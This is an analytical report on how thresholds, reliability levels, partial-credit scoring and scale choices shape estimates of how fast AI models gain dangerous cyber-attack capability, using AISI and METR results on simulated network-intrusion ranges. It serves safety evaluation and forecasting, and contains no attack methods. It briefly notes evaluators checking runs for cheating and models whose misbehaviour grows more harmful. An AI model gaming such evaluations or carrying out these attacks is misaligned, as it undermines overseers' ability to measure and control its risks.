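# How the choice of capability threshold shapes dangerous-capability trend estimates

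## What a capability threshold and a trend estimate are

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body that tests advanced AI systems, partly to find out how fast they are gaining abilities that could do serious harm. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, estimated that the length of hacking task an AI model can complete without help was doubling roughly every eight months. By May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* put the doubling time at 4.7 months. At the first rate, the tasks get a little under three times as long in a year, and at the second, nearly six times as long.

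AISI read the change as an acceleration. But any such estimate also depends on the thresholds evaluators choose, such as how often a model must succeed at a task before they say it can do it. The rest of this report is about how much of this kind of change the choice of threshold can explain.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would make severe harm more likely. These evaluations usually cover help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, sophisticated cyber attacks, and AI research that an AI carries out on its own, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum's overview of practice among its member AI developers. Evaluators can't test whether a model can break into a real hospital network, so they use proxy tasks instead. In the usual procedure, as *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart,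 2024) describes it, evaluators work out how an AI system could cause harm, design proxy tasks that require the same abilities, try hard to get the model to do them, and take some action, such as withholding the model, if it succeeds. This procedure assumes that a model that fails the proxy tasks would also fail at the real ones, and Barnett and Thiergart doubted that anyone can currently justify that assumption for AI systems acting on their own.

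Testing existing models is separate from forecasting what future models will be able to do, since nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. A trend estimate is an attempt to forecast future models' capabilities from the test results of existing ones.

### From one attempt to a public claim

METR, a research non-profit whose method AISI adopted for its cyber trend, publishes enough detail to trace a single result from start to finish. The method starts with a task suite, a fixed set of test tasks for comparing models. METR's suite has about 230 tasks, which take a person anywhere from one second to more than 20 hours, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Most of them involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.

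The model gets some tools and one task, and works until it finishes or uses up its allowance of time and text. A program marks the attempt as a pass or a fail. METR repeats this about six to eight times for every task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, human reviewers then check any suspicious runs for cheating and correct the marks if necessary. Six passes in eight attempts give a success rate of 75% on a task.

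The success rates then go into a single figure for the whole suite, most simply an average. AISI reported in 2025 that models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks (for somebody with less than a year's experience) half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. An average is easy to understand, but it can't rise above 100%, which makes it awkward for tracking a long trend.

METR takes another route. It gives every task a length, meaning the time that a skilled person needs to complete it, and fits a curve to show how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. That is the model's success curve. (An evaluator who has some other measure of difficulty can draw the same sort of curve with that.) The time horizon is the length of task at which the curve passes through a stated success rate, such as 50% or 80%. Here are invented success rates for two models:

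| Time the task takes a person | Model A, released in January | Model B, released in September |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 80% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 6% | 20% |

At a success rate of 50%, Model A has a time horizon of one hour and Model B has a time horizon of four hours. The horizon doubled twice in the eight months between the two releases, so its doubling time is four months, assuming exponential growth. Real trend estimates use more than two models. AISI fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the models that were the most capable at each moment, and warns that the result is neither a prediction nor a fixed law.

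A time horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take people, not how long an AI can work unsupervised. METR finds that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times come from skilled contractors who are new to the project, so a two-hour task may take much less time for somebody who knows the code. A 50% horizon describes the average success rate across tasks of that length, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks close to its horizon of about two and a quarter hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at around a third, always failed at around a third, and was inconsistent only on the rest.

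AISI explains in full what its 16-minute result for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, means. The model would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble those in AISI's suite, the model runs in AISI's testing setup, and it processes no more than 2.5 million tokens (the small units of text that models read and write) on each task. People leave out most of these details when they repeat the number.

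Officials then act on the figures. AISI tracks how fast AI's cyber capabilities are improving to inform how governments prepare, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations. The NCSC published its advice in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* on 1 December 2026, after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test AISI has built. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC wants organisations to expose less to the internet and patch software within hours.

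### Four thresholds on the way

People use "threshold" for four lines drawn at different points between the attempt and the decision, so each line needs its own name.

The pass criterion is the rule for counting a single attempt at a task as a success. For a hacking task, it can be as simple as whether the model found a secret file. Grading biology tasks takes more judgement. AISI has AI models mark written laboratory protocols from 1 to 10, where a mark below 5 means the protocol lacks at least one essential component and would not work.

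The reliability level is the share of attempts that must succeed before evaluators say a model can do a task. METR publishes horizons at 50% and 80% but not at 99%, because a 99% estimate would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort it.

The score line is the result on a whole suite at which an evaluator concludes that a model has reached some level of capability, or can no longer rule that out. Sometimes the line is an older model's score. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers checking whether a new model scores consistently lower on biology tests than one they have already judged safe enough to release. If it does, they can usually stop testing.

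A framework threshold is a capability, described in a company's safety framework or in a rule, that triggers safeguards or other duties when a model has it. The Forum's example is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy weapons of mass destruction. No test suite measures this ability directly, so evaluators have to argue from test scores about whether a model has it.

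A hypothetical example shows how independent these are. A laboratory gives a model ten attempts at each of 20 hacking tasks, all of which require it to break into a server and copy a secret file. The laboratory counts the model as able to do a task if at least five attempts succeed. It has also decided in advance that a model that can do 12 of the tasks might be able to break into a small company's network unaided, which is the capability named in its framework. The model can do 13, so the laboratory applies its safeguards.

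Suppose the laboratory had changed only the pass criterion, so that getting into the server was enough even without the file. More attempts would pass, and the count might rise from 13 tasks to 16. If it had still required the file but asked for eight successes in ten instead of five, the count might fall to 9, and the model would fall below the score line on the same attempts. If it had kept the file requirement and five in ten but set the score line at 15, the count would be 13 and the model would still fall below the line.

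Changing the framework threshold affects how to interpret the model's score, even if every number stays the same. If the framework is rewritten to require safeguards only for a model that could break into a bank with a full-time security team, the model still does 13 tasks and still clears the line of 12. But 12 was the laboratory's guess about small companies, so clearing it is now weak evidence on whether the safeguards are due.

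### How capable, how fast and when

A threshold can affect the answers to three questions, and it need not affect them equally.

How capable a model is now is a question about level. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) addresses this question, offering a picture of "what frontier AI systems can and cannot currently do". The answer depends heavily on the threshold. Model A in the table has a horizon of one hour at 50% reliability but only 15 minutes at 80%. The gap can be wider for real models. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, at about 12 hours for 50% reliability and only a little over one hour for 80%, and someone could quote either figure in good faith.

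In the table, the choice of reliability level doesn't affect the growth rate. The 80% horizon goes from 15 minutes to one hour and the 50% horizon goes from one hour to four, and both have a doubling time of four months. The rates match because Model B is as reliable on tasks of any given length as Model A is on tasks a quarter as long. If Model B had improved on the long tasks but not on the short ones, the 50% horizon would have grown faster than the 80% horizon, and the choice of reliability level would have affected the growth rate as well as the horizon length.

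There is some evidence that rates hold up better than levels when evaluators change their methods. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, whereas a systematic error in the human times, about as large as the differences between people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This evidence is only suggestive here because the analysis concerned task length and not any of the four thresholds. It also left one possible bias untested. If METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, the doubling time could change too.

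A rate also needs a stated period. In one study, Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, found that offensive cyber ability doubled every 9.8 months counting from 2019 and every 5.7 months counting from 2024, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. A doubling may also represent different amounts of progress at different points on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

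Policy makers often most want to know when models will cross a given level. This is also the hardest question to answer, because errors in both the level and the rate affect the crossing date. If concern begins at a horizon of 16 hours and the trend in the table continues, Model B is two doublings short at 50% reliability, which puts the crossing eight months after its release, the following May. At 80% reliability it is four doublings short, which puts the crossing in the January after that, eight months later, even though the rate is the same at both reliability levels.

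Uncertainty about the rate matters more the further away the threshold is. Four doublings take 32 months at AISI's first estimate of eight months per doubling, and about 19 months at its second estimate of 4.7. Official warnings have so far mostly addressed only the rate of progress. In June 2026 the heads of the cyber security agencies of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand said that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date in "months, not years" (Computer Weekly, *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes*, 2026). That is true with a doubling time of 4.7 months and roughly true with one of eight. AISI said explicitly that its evidence could not show when AI will reach any particular capability threshold. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), that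 the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are becoming harder to measure as they grow.

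## Why easy and hard thresholds show different growth

Suppose an AI system's underlying ability improves by the same amount every year. An easy test will show progress slowing down, and a hard test will show it speeding up. Both results are accurate, and they differ because of the shape of the curve that connects ability to success.

The ability in question is latent ability, which nobody observes directly and evaluators infer from test results. Call it θ, and call the difficulty of a task b. The usual starting point is a formula from item response theory, a branch of statistics that exam designers use to put people and questions on one scale. It gives the chance p of passing as

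p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty matches its ability, and that chance rises along an S-shaped (logistic) curve as its ability exceeds the difficulty. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this curve to estimate the difficulty of the questions in 25 AI benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) applies a similar curve to scores on whole benchmarks, on the reasoning that models score 0% when a benchmark is far too hard and 100% when it is far too easy, with a smooth change in between.

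A stricter pass criterion works like a harder task. In the earlier hacking example, requiring the model to get the secret file as well as enter the server raises b.

The formula's derivative with respect to ability, θ, is p(1 − p), so the pass rate rises at p(1 − p) times the speed at which ability rises. This factor is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.09 when p is 10% or 90%, and about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%. If ability rises by two units a year, the pass rate is rising at 50 percentage points a year when it reaches 50%, 18 points a year at 10% or 90%, and only about 2 points a year at 1% or 99%.

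### One ability, three tasks

In a hypothetical example, three models a year apart have abilities of −2, 0 and 2, and each attempts an easy task (b = −2), a medium one (b = 0) and a hard one (b = 4).

| Task | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Yearly gain in percentage points | Yearly growth as a ratio | Yearly gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 88% | 98% | 38, then 10 | 1.8, then 1.1 | 2, then 2 |
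| Middling | 12% | 50% | 88% | 38, then 38 | 4.2, then 1.8 | 2, then 2 |
| Hard | 0.25% | 1.8% | 12% | 1.6, then 10 | 7.3, then 6.6 | 2, then 2 |

In percentage points, progress on the easy task slows to about a quarter of its earlier pace, progress on the medium task stays steady, and progress on the hard task speeds up more than sixfold. Measured as a ratio, performance on the hard task grows roughly sevenfold each year, while performance on the easy task is hardly growing by the second year.

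The last column uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the chance of passing and 1 − p is the chance of failing. Under the logistic formula, the log-odds equal θ − b, so they rise by two a year on every task.

The failure rate on the easy task falls from 50% to 12% to 1.8%, first by a factor of about four and then by a factor of more than six. An engineer who needs a reliable tool could fairly call that an acceleration, although the same results look like a slowdown when measured in percentage points.

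The choice of scale matters most for forecasts. An analyst in year 2 who predicts next year's pass rate on the hard task would get 22% by adding another 10 points, but 79% by multiplying by 6.6 again. If ability keeps rising by two units a year, the correct answer is 50%.

Schools faced this problem before AI evaluators did. Under the No Child Left Behind Act, American states reported the share of pupils who scored above a "proficient" line. That share moves a lot when many pupils score close to the line and very little when few do, regardless of how much the pupils have learned. Ho (2008) describes the statistic's limitations in *The problem with “proficiency”*. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) makes a related point about whole AI benchmarks: the items that distinguish between systems are near the moving frontier of ability.

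### Tasks with many parts

A cyber attack may require a model to get into a network, find the right machine, gain control of it and copy data out. If the model must complete every step to pass, and success on each step is independent of the others, its chance of passing is the product of its chances of completing each step.

| Success on each part | Success on all 10 parts | Success on all 32 parts |
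|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 35% | 3.4% |
| 95% | 60% | 19% |

Going down the table, success on each part rises by 10 points and then by 5. Success on the ten-part task rises by 24 points and then 25, so the slowdown disappears. Success on the 32-part task rises by about 3 points and then 16, which looks like a sharp acceleration. In ratios, though, it grows 43-fold and then less than sixfold, so progress on the same task speeds up when measured in points and slows down when measured in ratios. For n parts, the proportional growth rate of the whole is n times that of a single part.

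Alpay and Alakkad (2026), in *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, worked out how much later models clear a threshold when several fields of an answer must be right together. They assumed that the error on each field falls as a power of the model's scale, with exponent α. Requiring k correct fields then multiplies the scale needed by k to the power 1/α. With α at one half, for example, requiring ten correct fields instead of one takes 100 times the scale. When they tested a panel of real models, scores on a multi-field answer stayed near zero until a single system cleared the threshold, while a graded score rose smoothly. Results like this are part of the debate over whether "emergent" abilities come from the metric.

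Multiplying the success rates of a task's parts is correct only if the parts fail independently, and correlated failures can change the result greatly. In the extreme case, where each attempt gets either every part right or every part wrong, the whole task succeeds as often as a single part. A milder case is more realistic. Suppose a model averages 90% per part, with 99% on half the tasks and 81% on the other half. It then completes 51% of ten-part tasks instead of 35%, and 36% of 32-part tasks instead of 3.4%, with nearly all of the 32-part successes coming from the easier half.

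Real tasks do differ in this way. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports, citing Fithian, that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs on the same task in METR's data, the runs all succeeded or all failed. If runs were independent, about 60% would be expected. This figure compares whole attempts, so it doesn't measure the correlation between parts of one attempt, which the product rule needs. It does suggest that averaging over easy and hard tasks and then multiplying would mislead.

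A part of a long task can also be harder than it would be alone, which pushes the true success rate below the product of the parts' separate success rates. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) chose questions that a model had answered correctly in all three attempts and put several in one prompt. With ten graduate-level science questions together, the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on each question fell by about 7 percentage points. The models in the study generally spent less reasoning on each question as the group grew. By the median fit, a question in a group of ten got less than a third of the reasoning it got alone.

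Zhao found something similar with chains of simple arithmetic. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain stopped there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same chain continued to step 48. Most of the drop seems to come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Whatever the cause, an evaluator who multiplied per-step success rates from the short chains would have predicted too high a success rate on the long ones.

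### When the threshold leaves the growth rate alone

The many-part example also shows steady growth if we fix the success rate and measure how many parts the model can complete, instead of fixing the number of parts and measuring how often it succeeds. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula: a model that gets each part right with probability p can complete ln(q)/ln(p) parts at a success rate of q. As success per part rises from 80% to 90% to 95%, the number of parts that the model can complete half the time roughly doubles with each increase, from 3.1 to 6.6 to 13.5. The number it can complete 80% of the time also roughly doubles, from 1.0 to 2.1 to 4.4.

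Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) makes the same calculation but measures task length in human working time instead of number of parts. If an agent's risk of failure is constant for each minute the task would take a person, its 80% time horizon is always 0.322 times its 50% time horizon. If the 50% horizon doubles every seven months, the 80% horizon grows at the same rate and reaches any given length about 11 months later.

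The risk doesn't have to be constant for this to hold. If the success curve keeps its shape from one model to the next and only shifts along the axis of difficulty, or of task length on a logarithmic scale, every point on it moves the same distance. Horizons at all reliability levels then grow at the same rate at any given time. If the curve also shifts at a constant speed, that rate stays the same over time. The logarithm of the horizon at reliability level q is θ(t) − c(q), where θ(t) is the curve's position at time t and c(q) depends only on the reliability level. Because c(q) doesn't change over time, it drops out of the growth rate.

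The three tasks in the first table meet this condition, even though their pass rates grow differently. The difficulty that the models can handle half the time goes from −2 to 0 to 2, and the difficulty they can handle 88% of the time goes from −4 to −2 to 0, so both rise by 2 at each step. Under this condition, the difficulty reached at a fixed success rate grows equally fast whichever success rate is chosen, but the pass rate on a fixed task can still grow differently from one task to another.

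METR's early data show nearly the same growth at easy and hard thresholds. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports doubling times of 204 days at 80% reliability and 207 days at 50%, although the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter. A constant risk of failure would make them only three times shorter, and Ord later concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the risk probably falls as a task proceeds. Zhao disputes that inference because a mixture of tasks, each with its own constant risk, can produce the same curve of success rate against task length. If the curve's shape is stable, the growth rate is the same whichever explanation is right.

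The condition fails if slope, which is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, differs between models. The invented Models A and B have 50% horizons of one hour and four hours. If Model B's success curve had half the slope of Model A's, its 80% horizon would be 15 minutes, the same as Model A's. For real AI systems, Fithian found that one slope shared by all of them predicted held-out results better than separate slopes did on 11 of 12 measures.

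Score ceilings and floors also change the curve's shape. If a few questions have wrong answer keys, even a perfect model can't reach 100%, and on a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing scores about 25%. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fitted ceilings of 94% for MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 92% for GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, though it presents its statistical conclusions as provisional. With a 92% ceiling, scores on the easy task in the first table would be 46%, 81% and 90%. The log-odds would rise by 1.6 and then by 0.8, a false slowdown, and no model would reach a score threshold of 95%.

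Uneven spacing of task difficulty distorts the score of a whole task suite. Suppose half the tasks in a suite are like the easy one above and half are like the hard one. If ability rises by two units a year for four years, the average score goes from 25% to 45%, 55%, 75% and then 94%. The yearly gain halves in the second year and then recovers, and an observer might well attribute this to something other than the spacing of the tasks.

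Sun and colleagues proved that if a model improves only within a stretch of difficulty no wider than the largest gap between a benchmark's items, the improvement may not show up in the results at all, however many times evaluators repeat the test. Such a gap can also hide the fact that a model has crossed a dangerous-capability threshold. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a theoretical model in which the chance of detecting that a system has passed a danger level depends on how sensitive the tests are between that level and the system's true level. The chance is zero if there are no tests in that range.

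The spacing of tasks also matters for time horizons. *How to game the METR plot*, an online post, argued that METR's exponential trend follows almost automatically from fitting a logistic curve. It also noted that only 14 of METR's tasks fell between one and four hours, the range the best models were passing through in 2025. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, replied that other curves give an exponential trend as well. The employee thinks the trend appears because the lengths of METR's tasks are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and average scores rise at a roughly constant rate. The reply is a good defence of the logistic curve, but it makes the spread of task lengths an important assumption.

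Finally, ability may not grow steadily. Suppose it rises by one unit a year until 2024 and by two units a year after that. A suite that was too easy by 2023 would record only the slow period, and a suite that was too hard until 2024 would record only the fast one. The difference between the easy and hard thresholds would then reflect a real acceleration, but an evaluator could tell only by comparing the dates each suite covers.

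### Whether log-odds are the right scale

All three tasks agree in log-odds because their numbers came from the logistic formula, so this agreement is not evidence that log-odds are the true measure of progress and the other scales are distortions.

The agreement easily fails for tasks with many parts. As success per part goes from 80% to 90% to 95%, the log-odds for a single part rise by 0.8 and then 0.7, which is nearly steady, but the log-odds for the 32-part task rise by 3.8 and then 1.9. A logistic formula that fits the parts therefore does not fit the whole task. The logarithm of −ln(p), where p is the success rate, is a better scale here because adding parts only adds a constant to it. Fogelson and colleagues derive a curve that suits this scale by treating an answer as a long run of tokens that must all be correct. An evaluator cannot determine which scale to use from a single task's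 pass rates at a few dates.

Zhao ran into this problem when comparing how much a longer task hurt accuracy on chains, where each step used the previous result, and on lists of separate sums. Accuracy fell more on the chains in percentage points (9.5 against 3.6), but more on the separate sums in log-odds, because they had started at 99.9%, where even a small loss is a large change in the odds. Zhao's preregistered plan didn't say what to do if the two scales gave different results, and Zhao reported the comparison as inconclusive.

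Even if the logistic formula held exactly, log-odds might not measure what people care about. Suppose criminals make 1,000 separate attacks each year, all about as difficult as the hard task in the first table. They would expect between two and three successes in year 0, 18 in year 1 and 119 in year 2. Ability rose by the same amount in both years, but the second year added more than six times as many successful attacks. If each success does similar damage, expected harm is proportional to the raw probability, so it accelerates too.

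The damage per success can also change. Fogelson and colleagues describe a model that misbehaves less often but does more harm each time because it is more capable. If the frequency halves every year while the damage triples, expected harm grows by half every year, but someone looking at a chart of frequency alone would think the problem was being solved. For other dangers, they suggest that most of the harm may come once a model can reliably do something at all, such as guide a novice through key steps towards a biological weapon. In that case, raising the success rate from 50% to 88% could matter a great deal and raising it from 88% to 98% very little, although each is a gain of about two in log-odds.

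## Pass or fail, partial credit and repeated attempts

Evaluators can score the same attempt at a task in several ways. Pass/fail (binary) scoring records only whether the attempt reached its goal. Partial credit also records how far it got. Evaluators can count the steps a model completed, or count milestones, which each cover several steps. Written work has no clear steps, so they can mark it against a graded rubric, which lists what a good answer contains. AISI marks laboratory protocols this way, from 1 to 10. If every protocol from one model gets a 2 and every protocol from its successor gets a 4, the successor is better, but neither has written a protocol that would work.

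In this invented example, two models each make five attempts at a ten-step task with milestones after steps four, seven and ten.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Steps completed in each attempt | 5, 6, 6, 6, 7 | 2, 3, 4, 10, 10 |
| Attempts that finished the task | 0% | 40% |
| Average steps, out of 10 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| Average milestones, out of 3 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| At least one success in five | No | Yes |
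| Five successes in five | No | No |

Model C completes slightly more steps on average, but only Model D ever finishes the task. Model D also earns more partial credit if milestones are counted instead of steps, because most of Model C's attempts end one step short of the second milestone. An evaluator would need to decide what kind of danger they were worried about before judging which model was more dangerous.

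Google DeepMind's dangerous-capability evaluations of 2024 also used a score called expert bits, which measured how much help a model needed from a human expert to finish a task. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice, so an expert who picks the best of a model's eight proposed actions contributes three bits. A model that needs 40 bits is further from doing the task alone than one that needs five, though both would fail a pass/fail test. Unlike a count of steps, this score covers the whole task, because the expert helps the model whenever it gets stuck. But every run takes an expert's time, and the score stays at zero once a model can finish alone. It suited the models of 2024, which rarely finished long tasks.

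### The Last Ones

AISI's test The Last Ones allows a real comparison of pass/fail scoring with partial credit. It is a cyber range, a simulated network for a model to attack, with a chain of 32 steps from surveying a small company's network to taking it over. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that completing the chain would take a person 20 hours. In the table, GPT-4o is an OpenAI model from 2024, and the other three are Anthropic models released between late 2025 and April 2026.

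| Model | Average steps, out of 32 | Full completions | Token budget per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.7 | 0 of 10 | 10 million |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 | 0 of 15 | 10 million, or 100 million in five runs |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 100 million |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 3 of 10 | 100 million |

The average number of steps rises with every model. The completion rate stays at zero for three models and then jumps to 30%. Before Mythos Preview, eight models had made more than 90 attempts in total without finishing, so anyone who counted only completions had no trend to fit.

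Extrapolating the rise in average steps from 11 to 16 would have predicted about 21 for the next model, close to Mythos Preview's 22. That forecast would not have shown that Mythos Preview would finish, because the average is 21 if every run stops at step 21, and also if a third of the runs finish and the rest stop around the middle.

The second pattern is closer to what happened. Ten runs averaging 22 steps make about 220 steps in total. The three completed runs account for 96, which leaves about 124 for the other seven, or roughly 18 each. On average, the failed Mythos Preview runs therefore got only about two steps further than the Opus 4.6 runs, and most of the rise from 16 to 22 came from the completed runs. A hard stretch somewhere in the middle of the range, followed by an easier one, would explain this, but ten runs are too few to be sure.

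The token budgets also make the table harder to interpret. Only five of the Opus 4.5 runs went past 10 million tokens, so its 0 of 15 is weaker evidence of inability than it looks. AISI finds that recent models benefit most from large budgets, so some of the rise from 1.7 steps to 16 comes from letting the newer models work for longer. The Decoder noted from AISI's chart that GPT-4o's progress flattened out early, so it would probably have gained little from the same budget.

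Published results for Mythos Preview on this range differ because they describe different checkpoints, or saved versions of a model that is still in development. The checkpoint in AISI's first report completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer one that AISI tested later completed it in 6 of 10.

The number of completions for GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from the same spring, is harder to settle. The Decoder first reported 2 in 10 attempts, and AISI reported 3 in 10 in May without explaining the change. AISI may have tested a different version, since The Decoder called the model "GPT-5.5-Cyber" when it covered the later figures, but nobody has confirmed this. The difference hardly matters for the trend, because a model with a 25% chance of finishing each run would finish two of ten about 28% of the time and three of ten about 25% of the time.

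Even a rise from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10 is weak evidence of improvement on its own. If both Mythos Preview checkpoints had a true success rate of 45%, chance would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. The newer checkpoint's result on AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, is better evidence, because it completed that range in 3 of 10 attempts and no model had completed it before.

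Small samples also make the first completions look more sudden than they may have been. If Opus 4.6 had a 10% chance of finishing, there would still be a 35% chance that all ten of its runs failed. A rise from 10% to 30% between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview would then be a large gain in an ability that Opus 4.6 already had. The average number of steps completed is less vulnerable to this problem because each run is scored from 0 to 32 rather than pass or fail. If the count varied between runs with a standard deviation of five steps, an average over ten runs would have a standard error of about 1.6 steps, so a gap of five steps between two models would probably be real.

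A record of partial progress can also show why a model failed. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint never completed Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. AISI reported that the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, so its zero is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment.

### What a step is worth

A serious weakness of partial credit is that steps aren't equal. The first steps on a range like The Last Ones involve looking around a network, as any administrator might, and a model that can do only those steps is no threat. Later steps may also be much harder. Counting each step as one thirty-second of an attack is a choice that affects the apparent growth rate.

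Suppose the first 16 steps of the range would take a person 4 of the 20 hours, and each of the last 16 would take an hour. (AISI estimated only the total, so this split is invented.) A model that completes 16 steps has done 50% of the attack by step count but 20% by human working time. A successor that completes 22 has done 69% by step count and 50% by time. The successor's score is therefore 38% higher by step count and 150% higher by time.

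Milestones are another way to weight the steps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 32 steps into nine milestones and scores progress by milestone. Each milestone covers between three and four steps on average, so a model can complete an extra step or two without changing its score. Where the boundaries are drawn therefore affects which improvements count. Pass/fail scoring is the extreme case, in which the last step gets all the weight.

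There is a good argument for that extreme. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates the expected harm from a type of attack by multiplying the number of attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm from each success. The chance of success follows the product rule, so in this model an attack that gets through 31 of 32 steps does no harm. If harm does arise this way, only completed attacks matter, and a rising average number of completed steps is at best an early sign of them.

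In a real attack, an intruder who never takes over the whole network may still steal something, and the victim still has to pay for the clean-up. A person can also continue from where a model gets stuck, so a model that reliably does the first 18 steps could save a skilled criminal a good deal of work even if it never finishes alone. A count of unaided completions would not include this help. Anterola and colleagues treat results from The Last Ones as the best public proxy for this type of ability, not as a direct estimate of how often real cybercrime would succeed.

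Partial credit is therefore best used as a warning that models may start to complete the full task. The warning is most reliable when the remaining steps resemble ones that models can already do, which evaluators can check by looking at where the failed runs stopped.

### Zero Energy

AISI's next big result came with much less warning. By the end of 2026, AISI had built a harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11 (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range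 to remain unsolved for much longer.

The headline results can't show whether partial scores gave any warning, because they count only complete solves and don't record whether GPT-5.6 Sol failed at the start or near the end. Partial credit is also harder to give on Zero Energy than on The Last Ones, where AISI planted a route and an evaluator can list the steps in advance and tick them off. Zero Energy has no planted route. AISI gave the models the goal of gaining administrative control over the research part of the network and left them to find a way, so an evaluator would have to judge whether a model's discovery was leading anywhere.

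Tests of single skills may also provide warning. Irregular, a security firm, ran such tests on two of the same models. According to its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, average success rose from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for GPT-6 Astra in simulated network attacks, from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting software flaws, and only from 51% to 52% in evading detection.

Modest gains like these near the top of the scale are what one would expect to see before a jump from no solves to all solves, if a long attack needs every part to work. An attack with 20 independent parts would succeed about 4% of the time at 85% per part and about 82% of the time at 99% per part. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores were thus a reason to think that its successor might do far better on long attacks, but they did not show that it would. A model can be excellent at separate skills and still fail to combine them, and a score of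 100% could come from a model that fails once in a hundred tries or from one that fails once in a thousand.

Irregular also concluded that the abilities it saw in GPT-6 Astra did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets, which seems to conflict with AISI's result. Part of the explanation may be what counted as a pass, since the range the models solved was somewhat easier than the one AISI had specified. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists AISI's caveats. The range had automated protection but no human or AI defenders responding to the attack, one of the usual Windows protections was off for technical reasons, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

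Reporting success on "every completed run" also involves a scoring decision about unfinished runs. If AISI had started one more GPT-6 Astra run that never finished, and had counted it as a failure, the success rate would have been 92%. Even 12 successes in 12 runs don't show perfect reliability, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would produce that result about 5% of the time.

Once every run succeeds, counting completions or steps can't show further progress, but measuring the time and cost of each run still can. Zorz reports that the median GPT-6 Astra run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while the median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The two models are equal on pass/fail scoring, although the older one needed more than two and a half times as much time and money.

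### One success in ten tries

AISI described Mythos Preview as the first model to solve The Last Ones after it succeeded in three of ten attempts. Another evaluator might have said that the model usually fails. The result depends on how many attempts a model gets and how many must succeed, which evaluators often don't report. An evaluator who counts a set of ten attempts as a pass if any one succeeds has loosened the pass criterion without changing the task.

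If p is the chance of success on a single try and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The chance that all k succeed is p^k. For ten tries:

| Success on a single try | At least one success in ten | Ten successes in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | Practically zero |
| 10% | 65% | Practically zero |
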